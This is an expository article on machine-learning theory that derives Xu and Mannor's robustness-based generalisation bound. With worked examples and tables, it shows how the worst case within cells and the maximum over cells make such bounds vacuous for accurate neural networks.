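# Why worst-case local robustness makes generalisation bounds vacuous for neural networks

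## Generalisation bounds and what makes one vacuous

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a machine-learning model's average loss on new data, calculated largely from its performance on its training data. Learning theorists have proved such bounds since the 1970s. For deep neural networks, most of these bounds are vacuous, meaning they are too high to rule out any possible result. For example, an upper limit of 1.3 on an error rate is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

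Robustness-based bounds divide the space of possible examples into regions. They rely on the idea that a model whose loss changes little within each region will do about as well on new data as on its training data. The bounds use the largest change in any region, so a single sensitive region can make the bound vacuous even for a network that is almost always right.

### Losses, gaps and probabilities

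Take a program that sorts photographs. Its training set $S$ holds $n$ examples, each an input $x$ (the photograph) with a label $y$ (the right answer). The theory assumes that all $n$ are independent draws from one distribution $P$, which also supplies the new examples. A loss function assigns a number $\ell(h,z)$ to each model $h$ and example $z=(x,y)$. The 0-1 loss, which matters most here, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. From the loss come two averages, which Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, define in the standard way, the training loss $L_S$ and the expected loss $L_P$:

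$$L_S(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,z_i),\qquad L_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\ell(h,z)$$

Under 0-1 loss, $L_P(h)$ is the model's error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows $P$, so practitioners estimate it on a test set that played no part in training. The difference $L_P(h)-L_S(h)$ is the generalisation gap. (Many authors take its absolute value. The sign turns out to matter below.)

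A typical bound has the form

$$L_P(h)\le L_S(h)+B(n,\delta)\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta,$$

where $B$ is whatever penalty the theorem supplies and $\delta$ is a small number that the user picks. The probability concerns the draw of the training set. With $\delta=0.01$, if a hundred laboratories each collected their own training set and trained their own model, then on average no more than one of them would hold a false bound.

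For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives the penalty $B=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, which is about 0.015 for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$. The inequality does not apply directly to a trained model, because training picks $h$ to fit $S$, which makes $L_S(h)$ a biased estimate of $L_P(h)$. For example, a lookup table that stores the training answers and guesses everywhere else has zero training loss, however badly it does on new photographs. Bounding a trained network's loss on new data from its training loss therefore takes a further argument, and that argument is what brings in worst cases.

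### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest possible loss. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 5.84% of the test images. A bound based on the size of its weights was $3.8\times10^{21}$ per cent. Another, which depends on a division of the example space into regions, was 90.58%. The second bound is not vacuous by this definition, because it is below 100%, but it is higher than the 90% error rate of guessing at random among ten classes.

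For the same network, Bazinet and colleagues also obtained a bound of 17.36% by training a second network that is easier to certify and measuring how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. Vacuousness is therefore a property of the bound and its proof, since the same excellent network can have both a useless bound and a decent one.

For a long time nearly all generalisation bounds for deep networks were vacuous, but some now are not. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, pointed out that classical bounds need about as many training examples as the network has parameters. On MNIST, a set of some 60,000 handwritten digits, a network with 72 units in its first layer already has too many parameters. They obtained error bounds between 16% and 22% for networks with randomly perturbed weights on a two-class version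 of MNIST. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, certified an error of at most 12.4% for an unmodified network on CIFAR-10 and at most 44.6% for another on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report a bound of 0.3 for a large image network whose validation error is 0.2.

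A non-vacuous bound is useful for certification and, probably more importantly, for explanation. Someone who must rely on a network wants a guaranteed ceiling on its error, and a ceiling above 1 guarantees nothing. For this purpose, though, a held-out test set is usually better (in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments it gave about 3%, while their bounds gave 16–22%). Explanation matters because networks of the kind that classify real photographs well can also fit randomly shuffled labels almost perfectly, so a low training loss cannot by itself explain good performance on new data. If a theorist proposes that the explanation is small weights, or a loss that changes little near the training examples, they need a theorem showing that this property leads to a low expected loss. A bound of 1.3 does not show this, because it would also hold for a network that fails on everything. Such a bound might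 still be of some use if it ranked networks correctly, but that is a separate empirical claim, and Bazinet and colleagues note that weight-based bounds sometimes rank networks in the wrong order.

### Suprema, averages and cells

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For a finite list, it is the maximum. Suppose that a model's loss changes by 0.01 at nine places and by 1 at a tenth. If all ten places are equally likely, the average change is 0.109 and the supremum is 1. If only one new example in a million falls at the tenth place, the average drops to about 0.01, but the supremum is still 1 because it does not depend on probability. An expected loss is an average, so a proof can validly bound it by a supremum, but the bound can be far larger than the average.

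Robustness-based bounds take their supremum within cells, the $K$ disjoint regions into which the theorist divides the space of examples before seeing the training data. An example is an input with a label, so the division can use both. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010), which introduced this approach, first divides the inputs into small regions and then splits each region by label. With two classes, "cat" and "dog", each region of similar photographs becomes two label-split cells, one for cats and one for dogs. The split matters under 0-1 loss because a model that answers "cat" throughout a region containing both animals has a loss of 0 on the cats and 1 on the dogs. If the cells were based on inputs alone, the loss would change by the largest possible amount within that cell, even though the model's answer never changed.

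The number of cells a division needs depends on a covering number. The covering number of a set at radius $r$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $r$ that together cover it. The interval from 0 to 1 needs five balls of radius 0.1. With distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, the unit square needs 25 and the unit cube 125. Xu and Mannor build cells from such a cover for a classifier with a margin, meaning that every training input lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from the decision boundary. They cover the inputs with balls of radius $\gamma/2$, so that no region is wider than $\gamma$, and then split each region by label. Within a cell that contains a training example, the label and the prediction are both constant, so the loss is too.

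Without such a margin, one can bound the change using a Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3. The function $x^2$ has constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 but only 0.2 on the interval from 0 to 0.1, so the constant for one cell can be far smaller than the constant for the whole space. Xu and Mannor apply this to linear regression with absolute error as the loss. If the weight vector has length at most $c$, and no cell is wider than $w$ in either inputs or labels, then the loss changes by at most $(c+1)w$ within a cell, which is 0.3 when $c=2$ and $w=0.1$. This method doesn't work for the 0-1 loss of a classifier, because that loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, however close together the inputs on either side are.

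An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model that classified the original correctly misclassifies the changed version. Consider a classifier that answers "day" whenever 1,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 500. It correctly classifies a daytime photograph with a sum of 505. Darkening every pixel by 0.01, which no viewer would notice, lowers the sum to 495 and changes the answer to "night". If the original is a training example and the darkened photograph lies in the same cell, the loss changes by 1 within that cell.

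### Two different worst cases

Two suprema appear in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. The older one runs over models. Since training might pick any hypothesis $h$ from some class $\mathcal{H}$ (say, every setting of a network's weights), one can protect against the choice by bounding the gap for all of them at once. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, write this argument, called uniform convergence, as a one-line inequality. For the learned model $h_S$,

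$$L_P(h_S)\le L_S(h_S)+\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[L_P(h)-L_S(h)].$$

Robustness bounds fix the learned model $h_S$ and vary the input. They take the supremum of $|\ell(h_S,s)-\ell(h_S,z)|$ over training examples $s$ and other points $z$ in the same cell as $s$.

A toy case shows how far apart the two can be. Let there be five equally likely examples, of which training used the first two, and three models with these 0-1 losses:

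| Model | Losses on training examples 1, 2 | Losses on new examples 3, 4, 5 | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Suppose that training picked A, whose true gap is 0.2, and that all five examples lie in one cell. Both worst cases exceed this gap, for unrelated reasons. The supremum over models is 0.4 because of B, which training did not pick. The supremum over inputs is 1 because of A's single mistake on example 5.

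The best-known criticism of worst-case reasoning in deep learning concerns the supremum over models. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) first trained networks on growing portions of MNIST, updating the weights after every example. As the training set size $n$ grew, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two prominent uniform-convergence bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. They then proved that in some settings shrinking $\mathcal{H}$ to the models that training produces does not help, even when it is the smallest usable class.

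The simplest setting is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and a very large number of pure noise coordinates. One step of gradient descent adds each training example's noise to the weights. On a fresh input, the signal contributes about 4 to the score in favour of the right label and the stored noise contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is right. On a training input, that input's own noise adds about 32 more. If the sign of the noise is flipped in every training example, the noise contributes about −32 instead, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every flipped example wrong.

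Yet the flipped set is exactly as likely to be drawn from $P$ as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model, and each model has a different bad set. The bound must therefore cover a model with expected loss near 0 on a data set where its loss is 1, so the bound is near 1. Experiments showed the same pattern in a two-layer network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

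This rules out less than the paper's reputation suggests. The bad case is a model with a low expected loss and a high loss on the data set at hand, like model C in the table. Such a model inflates the supremum of the absolute gap, $|L_P(h)-L_S(h)|$, but an upper limit on expected loss needs only the signed gap. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) made this objection in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, and Ebtekar and colleagues state flatly that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter had already conceded the point about one-sided bounds, and answered that existing techniques in effect bound the absolute gap anyway.

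Zhou and colleagues studied a linear regression problem in which the learned predictor approaches the best possible one. They showed that uniform convergence explains this success if one considers only predictors that have small weights and fit the training data exactly. But weight-based bounds use a different kind of class, which contains every predictor with weights no larger than the learned predictor's. Over that class, even the signed gap grows without limit, as Zhou and colleagues conjectured and Ebtekar and colleagues later proved.

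None of this applies to robustness bounds, because they do not involve a class of models. In the two-spheres experiment, for example, Nagarajan and Kolter built the bad data set by moving each training point to the other sphere, a distance of only 0.1, and switching its label. If cells are split by label, the moved point and the original are always in different cells, so the network's error on the moved point adds nothing to the change in loss around the original.

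## How the robustness bound is derived

A robustness bound concerns a single trained model, so its derivation must account for the bias in that model's training loss without taking a supremum over models. Xu and Mannor count the training examples in each cell, because those counts do not depend on the model, and separately bound how much the model's loss can vary within a cell.

### The definition and the theorem

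Xu and Mannor call a learning algorithm $(K,\epsilon(\cdot))$-robust if one can divide the space of examples into $K$ cells so that the following holds for every training set $S$. Whenever a training example $s$ and any point $z$ lie in the same cell,

$$|\ell(h_S,s)-\ell(h_S,z)|\le\epsilon(S).$$

One of the two points must be a training example, so the condition does not limit the loss in a cell that contains no training examples. The other can be any point in the cell, however unlikely. $\epsilon(S)$ may depend on the training set, but the cells must be the same for all training sets.

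Write $C_i$ for cell $i$. Its local robustness level is the largest change in loss between a training example in the cell and any other point of the cell:

$$\epsilon_i=\sup_{s\in S\cap C_i,\ z\in C_i}|\ell(h_S,s)-\ell(h_S,z)|.$$

Than, Phan and Vu (2024) point out in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* that $\epsilon(S)$ is at least the largest $\epsilon_i$ of any occupied cell. From here on, $\epsilon(S)$ means that largest value. Under 0-1 loss it is either 0 or 1, because any two losses differ by either 0 or 1.

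The lecture notes *how to generalize algorithmically* (2018) describe robustness as "stability at test time". Under the older notion of algorithmic stability, an algorithm is stable if removing one training example barely changes the loss of the model it produces. Robustness concerns how the loss of a single trained model changes as the test example moves. Xu and Mannor show that Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, is robust but not stable.

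Their theorem assumes that the $n$ training examples are independent draws from $P$ and that the loss always lies between 0 and some number $M$. For a robust algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_P(h_S)-L_S(h_S)|\le\epsilon(S)+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The square root, multiplied by $M$, is the uncertainty term. Under 0-1 loss, $M=1$, so with 1,000 cells, 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.01$, this term is 0.167. The theorem then limits the gap to 0.167 if $\epsilon(S)=0$ and to 1.167 if $\epsilon(S)=1$.

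The theorem limits the gap in both directions. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) restates it as an upper limit on expected loss alone. People usually care about this direction because training can lower the training loss directly. The theorem is still used. For example, *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) applies a relaxed form, pseudo-robustness, in which some training examples may break the condition.

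### Splitting the gap in two

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a new example falls in cell $i$, and $n_i$ the number of training examples there. Let $a_i$ be the local average loss, meaning the model's expected loss on new examples in the cell, and $t_i$ its average loss on the training examples in the cell. Every example lies in exactly one cell, so both losses are weighted sums over cells:

$$L_P(h_S)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,a_i,\qquad L_S(h_S)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n}\,t_i.$$

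(In an empty cell $t_i$ has no meaning, but its weight is zero.) Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\sum_i (n_i/n)\,a_i$, gives

$$L_P(h_S)-L_S(h_S)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)a_i\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n}\,(a_i-t_i).$$

The left-hand sum is the frequency part, which is non-zero only if some cells' shares of the training set differ from their probabilities. The right-hand sum is the within-cell part, which compares new examples with training examples from the same cell. The derivation is exact up to this point and has not yet used a worst case.

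For example, suppose two cells are equally likely, and six of ten training examples fell in cell 1 and four in cell 2. The model is right on all ten and on every new example in cell 1, but wrong on 20% of new examples in cell 2. Its training loss is 0 and its expected loss is 0.1. The frequency part is $(0.5-0.6)\times 0+(0.5-0.4)\times 0.2=0.02$, and the within-cell part is $0.6\times 0+0.4\times 0.2=0.08$.

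### Bounding the frequency part

The local average losses $a_i$ are unknown, but none exceeds $M$, so the frequency part is at most $M\sum_i|p_i-n_i/n|$. In the example this step raises 0.02 to 0.2. What remains is a question about counts: how far can each cell's share of the training set stray from its true probability, in total over all cells? The Bretagnolle-Huber-Carol inequality gives the answer:

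$$\Pr\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{n_i}{n}-p_i\Big|\ge\lambda\Big\}\le 2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}.$$

*Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2021), a paper on voting power, includes a short proof in its appendix. The differences $n_i/n-p_i$ sum to zero, because the shares and the probabilities each sum to 1. The positive differences therefore make up half of the total absolute difference. So if that total reaches $\lambda$, some group of cells has a combined share of the training set that exceeds its combined probability by at least $\lambda/2$.

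For any one such group, chosen in advance, the combined share is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones (each training example either falls in the group or does not), so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an excess of $\lambda/2$ to $e^{-2n(\lambda/2)^2}=e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. There are $2^K$ possible groups of cells, so the probability that at least one has such an excess is at most the sum of these limits, $2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. Setting this sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the square root in the theorem, where $K\ln 2$ is the logarithm of the number of groups.

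This step is also what deals with the bias in the training loss. The inequality concerns only how many examples land in each cell, and the model appears nowhere in it. A training set with badly unrepresentative counts is therefore equally bad for every model, and all such training sets together have probability at most $\delta$. Training can pick whatever model it likes without making the counts any less representative. (In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, by contrast, each model had its own bad data set.)

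The drawback is the factor $M$, the largest possible loss. The proof uses it in place of the $a_i$ because they depend on the model, and therefore on the training set, so they cannot be treated as fixed weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues later found a sharper uncertainty term, which depends mainly on the number of occupied cells.

The argument fails if the theorist chooses the cells after seeing $S$. Suppose that inputs vary continuously, so that no new example exactly repeats an old one, and that one cell contains all the training examples and the other contains everything else. The first cell has a share of 1 and a probability of 0, while the second has a share of 0 and a probability of 1. The total difference is therefore 2, whereas for two cells fixed in advance, with 10,000 training examples and $\delta=0.01$, the inequality would have limited it to 0.035. Xu and Mannor say that their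 proof does not extend straightforwardly to cells that adapt to the training set, and leave the question for future work.

The bound allows a limited choice of division after training. This helps when, for example, the right cell size depends on a classifier's margin, which is usually known only after training. One can fix one division for each number of cells $K$ beforehand and choose among them afterwards, provided $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound is replaced by $\ln(K(K+1)/\delta)$. The theorem then fails for a given $K$ with probability at most $\delta/(K(K+1))$, and these probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $K$. With 1,000 cells and 50,000 examples, the replacement raises the uncertainty term only from 0.167 to 0.169.

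### Bounding the within-cell part

The quantity $a_i-t_i$ is the difference between an average over new examples and an average over training examples. Its size is therefore at most the average sensitivity of the cell, the mean difference in loss between its training examples and random new examples from it:

$$\bar\epsilon_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{s\in S\cap C_i}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\,|\ell(h_S,s)-\ell(h_S,z)|\ \big|\ z\in C_i\big].$$

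The rest of the proof is a chain of inequalities, with all sums taken over occupied cells:

$$\Big|\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}(a_i-t_i)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\bar\epsilon_i\;\overset{(1)}{\le}\;\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\epsilon_i\;\overset{(2)}{\le}\;\epsilon(S).$$

The derivation takes a worst case at each of the two numbered steps. Step (1) replaces the average change in loss within each cell with the largest change. Step (2) replaces each cell's largest change with the largest in any occupied cell. Xu and Mannor go straight to the maximum within each cell, but the average is implicit in their argument, and writing it out shows how step (1) loosens the bound.

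In the two-cell example, the average sensitivity is 0 in cell 1 and 0.2 in cell 2, so the weighted sum is still 0.08. Step (1) replaces the 0.2 with 1, because some point in cell 2 has a loss of 1 while the training examples there have a loss of 0. This raises the sum to 0.4. Step (2) assigns 1 to cell 1 as well, although the model never errs there, and the bound rises from 0.4 to 1.

Adding the uncertainty term for $\delta=0.01$ gives a bound of about 2.1 on an error rate of 10%. Much of that excess comes from having only ten training examples. With 10,000 examples and the same behaviour in each cell, the uncertainty term would be 0.035 and the bound about 1.03, which is still vacuous. The factor $M$ is also a worst case, but it multiplies a quantity that shrinks as $n$ grows, whereas the robustness term does not contain $n$. For a fixed model and fixed cells, extra training examples cannot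 lower $\epsilon(S)$ and may raise it, since each one adds comparisons and may occupy a new cell.

These steps are useful in practice because average sensitivity depends on $P$, which is unknown, whereas one can sometimes bound the largest change using only the model and the cells.

The definition of robustness is stricter than an upper limit on expected loss requires in two ways. First, it covers every possible training set, but the proof uses the condition only for the training set drawn. Second, it counts decreases in loss as well as increases. If the model errs on one training example and is right everywhere else in that example's cell, then $\epsilon_i=1$, even though the cell's new examples have a lower loss than its training examples.

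### Cases where the robustness term is zero

In Xu and Mannor's large-margin example, both worst-case steps cost nothing. With label-split cells no wider than the margin $\gamma$, the loss is constant within every occupied cell, so $\epsilon(S)=0$. (Strictly, the cells should be slightly narrower than $\gamma$, because Xu and Mannor's definition of a margin covers only distances below $\gamma$ and leaves out $\gamma$ itself.)

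For two classes, the number of cells is twice the covering number at radius $\gamma/2$, and the bound on the gap is just the uncertainty term because $\epsilon(S)=0$. Suppose the inputs fill the unit square, which 25 balls of radius 0.1 cover, and the margin is a little over 0.2. Splitting by label then gives 50 cells. With 10,000 training examples and $\delta=0.01$, the gap is at most 0.089, so a classifier with no training errors has an error rate of at most 8.9%. If the inputs filled a six-dimensional cube instead, $\epsilon(S)$ would still be 0, but there would be 31,250 cells and the bound would be about 2.1.

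*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applies the argument to deep networks. It defines the margin of a training example as the radius of the largest ball around its input that stays inside the region where the network gives the correct label. If every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$, the robustness term is again zero, and the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

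A classifier can have $\epsilon(S)=0$ and still make many mistakes. Another of Xu and Mannor's examples is majority voting, which divides the inputs into regions and gives each region the most common label among its training examples. If a region's training examples are seven cats and three dogs, the classifier labels every input there "cat", and its loss is constant within each of the two label-split cells. The three errors count towards the training loss, but they don't make the bound invalid or looser. Xu and Mannor note that the bound for this method shrinks at the best possible rate, $\sqrt{K/n}$. $\epsilon(S)$ therefore rises only when a single label-split cell that contains a training example has both right and wrong answers.

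For neural networks in general, Xu and Mannor bound the change in loss by tracking a change in the input through the layers. Suppose the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to at most $\alpha$, and the activation function (the non-linear function each unit applies) has Lipschitz constant $\beta$. Each layer can then magnify a change by a factor of at most $\alpha\beta$, so after $d$ layers, two inputs at most $\gamma$ apart give outputs at most $(\alpha\beta)^d\gamma$ apart. This limit does not depend on the number of units per layer, unlike classical bounds that count parameters.

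This calculation does not apply directly to 0-1 loss, because that loss jumps at the decision boundary. Xu and Mannor avoid the problem by labelling the two classes $-1$ and $+1$ and using the absolute difference between output and label as the loss. That difference is at least 1 whenever the output has the wrong sign, so any upper bound on its average also bounds the error rate. The resulting guarantee is weak for deep networks. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$ and ten layers, the magnification factor is 59,049, so cells would have to be narrower than about 0.000017 for the calculation to limit the change in output to less than 1.

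### The lookup-table test

The robustness term causes a lot of trouble, but the uncertainty term alone would not give a valid bound, as a lookup table of training answers shows. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes one that returns the same fixed answer for every new input. In the book's example, that answer is right half the time, so the expected loss is 1/2.

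A lookup table could give the wrong answer on every input outside the training set. If the inputs follow a continuous distribution, its expected loss is 1. Nobody would build such a table, but a theorem that holds for every learning algorithm and every distribution must also hold for this table.

Suppose a bound of the form $L_P(h_S)\le L_S(h_S)+B$ held for all learning algorithms, where $B$ depends only on $n$, $K$ and $\delta$. For the table, this becomes $1\le 0+B$, so $B$ is at least 1. Since $B$ is the same for every model, the bound is vacuous for all of them. Letting $B$ also depend on the training examples does not help, because one can build a table from any training set. A valid, non-vacuous bound must therefore either exclude such tables, as uniform convergence does by restricting the class of models, or contain a term that depends on how the trained model behaves away from its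 training examples.

The robustness term passes this test. With cells fixed in advance and continuous inputs, every occupied cell contains points besides the training examples (a cell of a few isolated points has probability zero, so no training example lands in it). The table's loss is 0 at the training examples and 1 at all other points, so $\epsilon_i=1$ in every occupied cell and $\epsilon(S)=1$. The bound is therefore 1 plus the uncertainty term, which is vacuous, as it should be for a model that is wrong on every new input. The bound would fail if the cells were drawn after training. If one cell held exactly the training examples and the other held everything else, $\epsilon(S)$ would be 0, and the formula would give the table an error rate of at most 3.5%.

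Xu and Mannor also argue that a much weaker form of robustness is necessary for generalisation. They call a learning method weakly robust if, as the training set grows, the model's average loss on every data set in some collection approaches its training loss, and the probability that a new data set belongs to this collection approaches 1. They prove that a method is weakly robust exactly when its generalisation gap tends to zero. These two conditions are close to equivalent by definition, because the average loss on a large new data set is nearly always close to the expected loss. Weak robustness also involves only averages over whole data sets, so the result gives no reason to think that the loss must be nearly constant within each cell.

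The lookup table also gives no reason to prefer the supremum to an average. Its average sensitivity in each occupied cell is 1, the same as its largest change, so a bound that stopped before step (1) would have detected its failure to generalise just as well. The average and the supremum differ for less extreme models. A network that is right on all its training examples and wrong on one new example in a thousand in every cell has an average sensitivity of 0.001, but its robustness term is 1, the same as the table's.

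## How one sensitive region sets the whole robustness term

In the robustness term, an inner supremum finds the largest change in loss within each occupied cell, and an outer maximum keeps only the largest of these values. A single sensitive point can therefore set the whole term, even if new examples rarely land near it.

Under 0-1 loss, if a cell contains a training example and the network classifies one point in the cell correctly and another incorrectly, then $\epsilon_i=1$, because the example's loss differs by 1 from the loss at one of those two points. Since $\epsilon(S)$ is the largest $\epsilon_i$, it also equals 1, regardless of the values in the other cells.

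Than and colleagues argue that robustness bounds are vacuous mainly because the robustness term takes the maximum $\epsilon_i$ over all cells. A single cell with $\epsilon_i=1$ gives a model the same robustness term as the worst possible model. Even excellent models make some mistakes, so Than and colleagues expect the bounds to be vacuous in practice. They also blame randomness in training, which can increase the maximum.

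Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. They trained six image networks, with validation accuracies from 92.0% to 94.3%, and divided the inputs into 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 cells. In all 24 combinations, the training loss plus the robustness term came to 1.00. They estimated the term from a finite set of images, which can miss sensitive points, so the estimate may be too low but not too high. Their cells depended only on the inputs, but splitting them by label would probably not have helped. Each network made several hundred errors on the 10,000 validation images, and a single error is enough to produce the same result if it shares a cell and a label with a correctly classified training image.

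### A thousand cells with one fault

Suppose that 1,000 label-split cells are equally likely and that a classifier fits all of its 1,000,000 training examples. On new examples, it is always right in 999 cells and wrong 10% of the time in the remaining cell. Its true error rate is $0.001\times 0.1=0.0001$.

(About 100 training examples will fall in the faulty tenth of that cell. The classifier gets them right because it has memorised them, while still misclassifying the inputs around them. If it had not memorised them, its training loss would be about 0.0001 and the rest of the calculation would not change.)

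The faulty cell holds about 1,000 training examples, so it is occupied, and $\epsilon(S)=1$. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound is

$$0+1+\sqrt{\frac{2\times 1000\ln 2+2\ln 100}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 1+0.037=1.037.$$

This is about 10,000 times the true error rate. A hundred times as much data would shrink the uncertainty term to 0.004, but the bound would still be above 1.

The maximum over cells loosens the bound far more here than the supremum within a cell. The faulty cell has an average sensitivity of 0.1 and holds about a thousandth of the training examples, so before either maximum is taken, the within-cell part of the gap is at most 0.0001. The supremum within the cell replaces 0.1 with 1, which raises this limit by a factor of 10, to 0.001. The maximum over cells then applies the faulty cell's value to all 1,000 cells, which raises the limit by a further factor of 1,000, to 1.

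If the classifier erred on only a millionth of the faulty cell, the inner supremum would be a million times the cell's error rate instead, and the bound would still be 1.037. The bound would also be 1.037 for a classifier that fits its training data and errs on a tenth of every cell, although that classifier's error rate is 1,000 times that in the original example.

Xu and Mannor's original paper included a partial remedy, a theorem for pseudo-robust algorithms that assigns the largest possible loss only to the training examples that break the robustness condition. Treating the 1,000 or so examples in the faulty cell as the exceptions gives a bound of about 0.038. Than and colleagues later proposed weighted bounds based on a related idea.

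### The chance of at least one faulty cell

One might hope that a sufficiently good network would have no faulty cells at all. Suppose that each of $K$ occupied cells has probability $q$ of containing both right and wrong predictions, independently of the others. All $K$ cells are free of such a mixture with probability $(1-q)^K$, so

$$\Pr\{\epsilon(S)=1\}=1-(1-q)^K.$$

| Chance $q$ that a given cell is faulty | 100 cells | 1,000 cells | 10,000 cells |
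|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 63.4% | 99.996% | almost 100% |

With 1,000 cells, a network would need $q$ below about 0.00005 to have a 95% chance of avoiding a vacuous bound. With 10,000 cells, $q$ would need to be ten times smaller.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because faulty cells probably cluster along the decision boundary. For a given $q$, clustering makes it more likely that a network has no faulty cells. However the faults are correlated, the chance of at least one faulty cell lies between $q$ and $Kq$. The rows of the table also don't show the effect of subdividing the same cells, because $q$ changes with cell size.

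For real networks, though, $q$ seems to be far too large for these qualifications to matter. In Than and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 cells, about 87% of a ResNet18's training images lay in cells where they found both right and wrong predictions. The example with one faulty cell in a thousand is therefore very favourable to the bound.

### Losses that change gradually

The problem arises partly because 0-1 loss has no intermediate values, whereas a continuous loss can change by a small amount. If a continuous loss changes by 0.3 in one cell and by 0.01 in all the others, $\epsilon(S)$ is 0.3. This is thirty times the change in the other cells, but it might still allow a useful bound.

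The outer maximum can still ruin the bound if the loss changes a lot within just one cell. Than and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. The loss for an image is minus the sum of its squared components along those directions, so it is never positive, and any bound above 0 is vacuous. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, the validation loss was −864, but the training loss plus the robustness term was 2,127, so the robustness term alone must have been roughly 3,000. Than and colleagues estimated the change in loss directly from images, so a crude sensitivity formula cannot explain the large robustness term.

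Usually one cannot search a whole cell, and a formula has to stand in for the search. The standard one uses a Lipschitz constant. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, and no cell is wider than $\gamma$, then

$$\epsilon(S)\le L\gamma.$$

This adds a third worst-case assumption, that the loss increases across the full width of a cell at the greatest rate found anywhere in the space.

For the feed-forward network described earlier, Xu and Mannor's formula is $\epsilon=\alpha^d\beta^d\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the number of layers $d$ whenever $\alpha\beta$ exceeds 1. (Their proof in fact gives $1+\alpha^d\beta^d$ in place of $\alpha^d\beta^d$, because the label can change as well as the input. The extra 1 disappears if every example in a cell has the same label.) With $\beta=1$ and cells of width 0.01, the formula gives these values for different limits $\alpha$ on each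 unit's incoming weights:

| $\alpha$ | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 10 | 10,000 | $1.1\times 10^{13}$ |

The loss is the absolute difference between label and output. If both lie between −1 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 2, so a value of 10,000 from the formula gives no information. The theorem could use 2 instead and be equally vacuous.

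The network in the top row, with $\alpha=0.9$, looks much better but can do very little. When inputs differ by at most 1 in any coordinate, the outputs of the ten-layer version differ by at most 0.35, so it cannot output values close to −1 for one class and close to +1 for the other. To fit two training inputs with opposite labels that are 0.5 apart, a network's output must change by nearly 2 between them, which requires a Lipschitz constant of about 4. A classifier therefore needs some sensitivity, and the question is how much the formula overstates the sensitivity it has.

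### Weight norms and measured sensitivity

The usual estimate of a large network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant if the activation functions have Lipschitz constant 1, as most common ones do. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives this limit from the rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants.

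The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant because different layers can stretch different directions. Suppose one weight matrix stretches the horizontal direction tenfold and shrinks the vertical one tenfold, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two matrices leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

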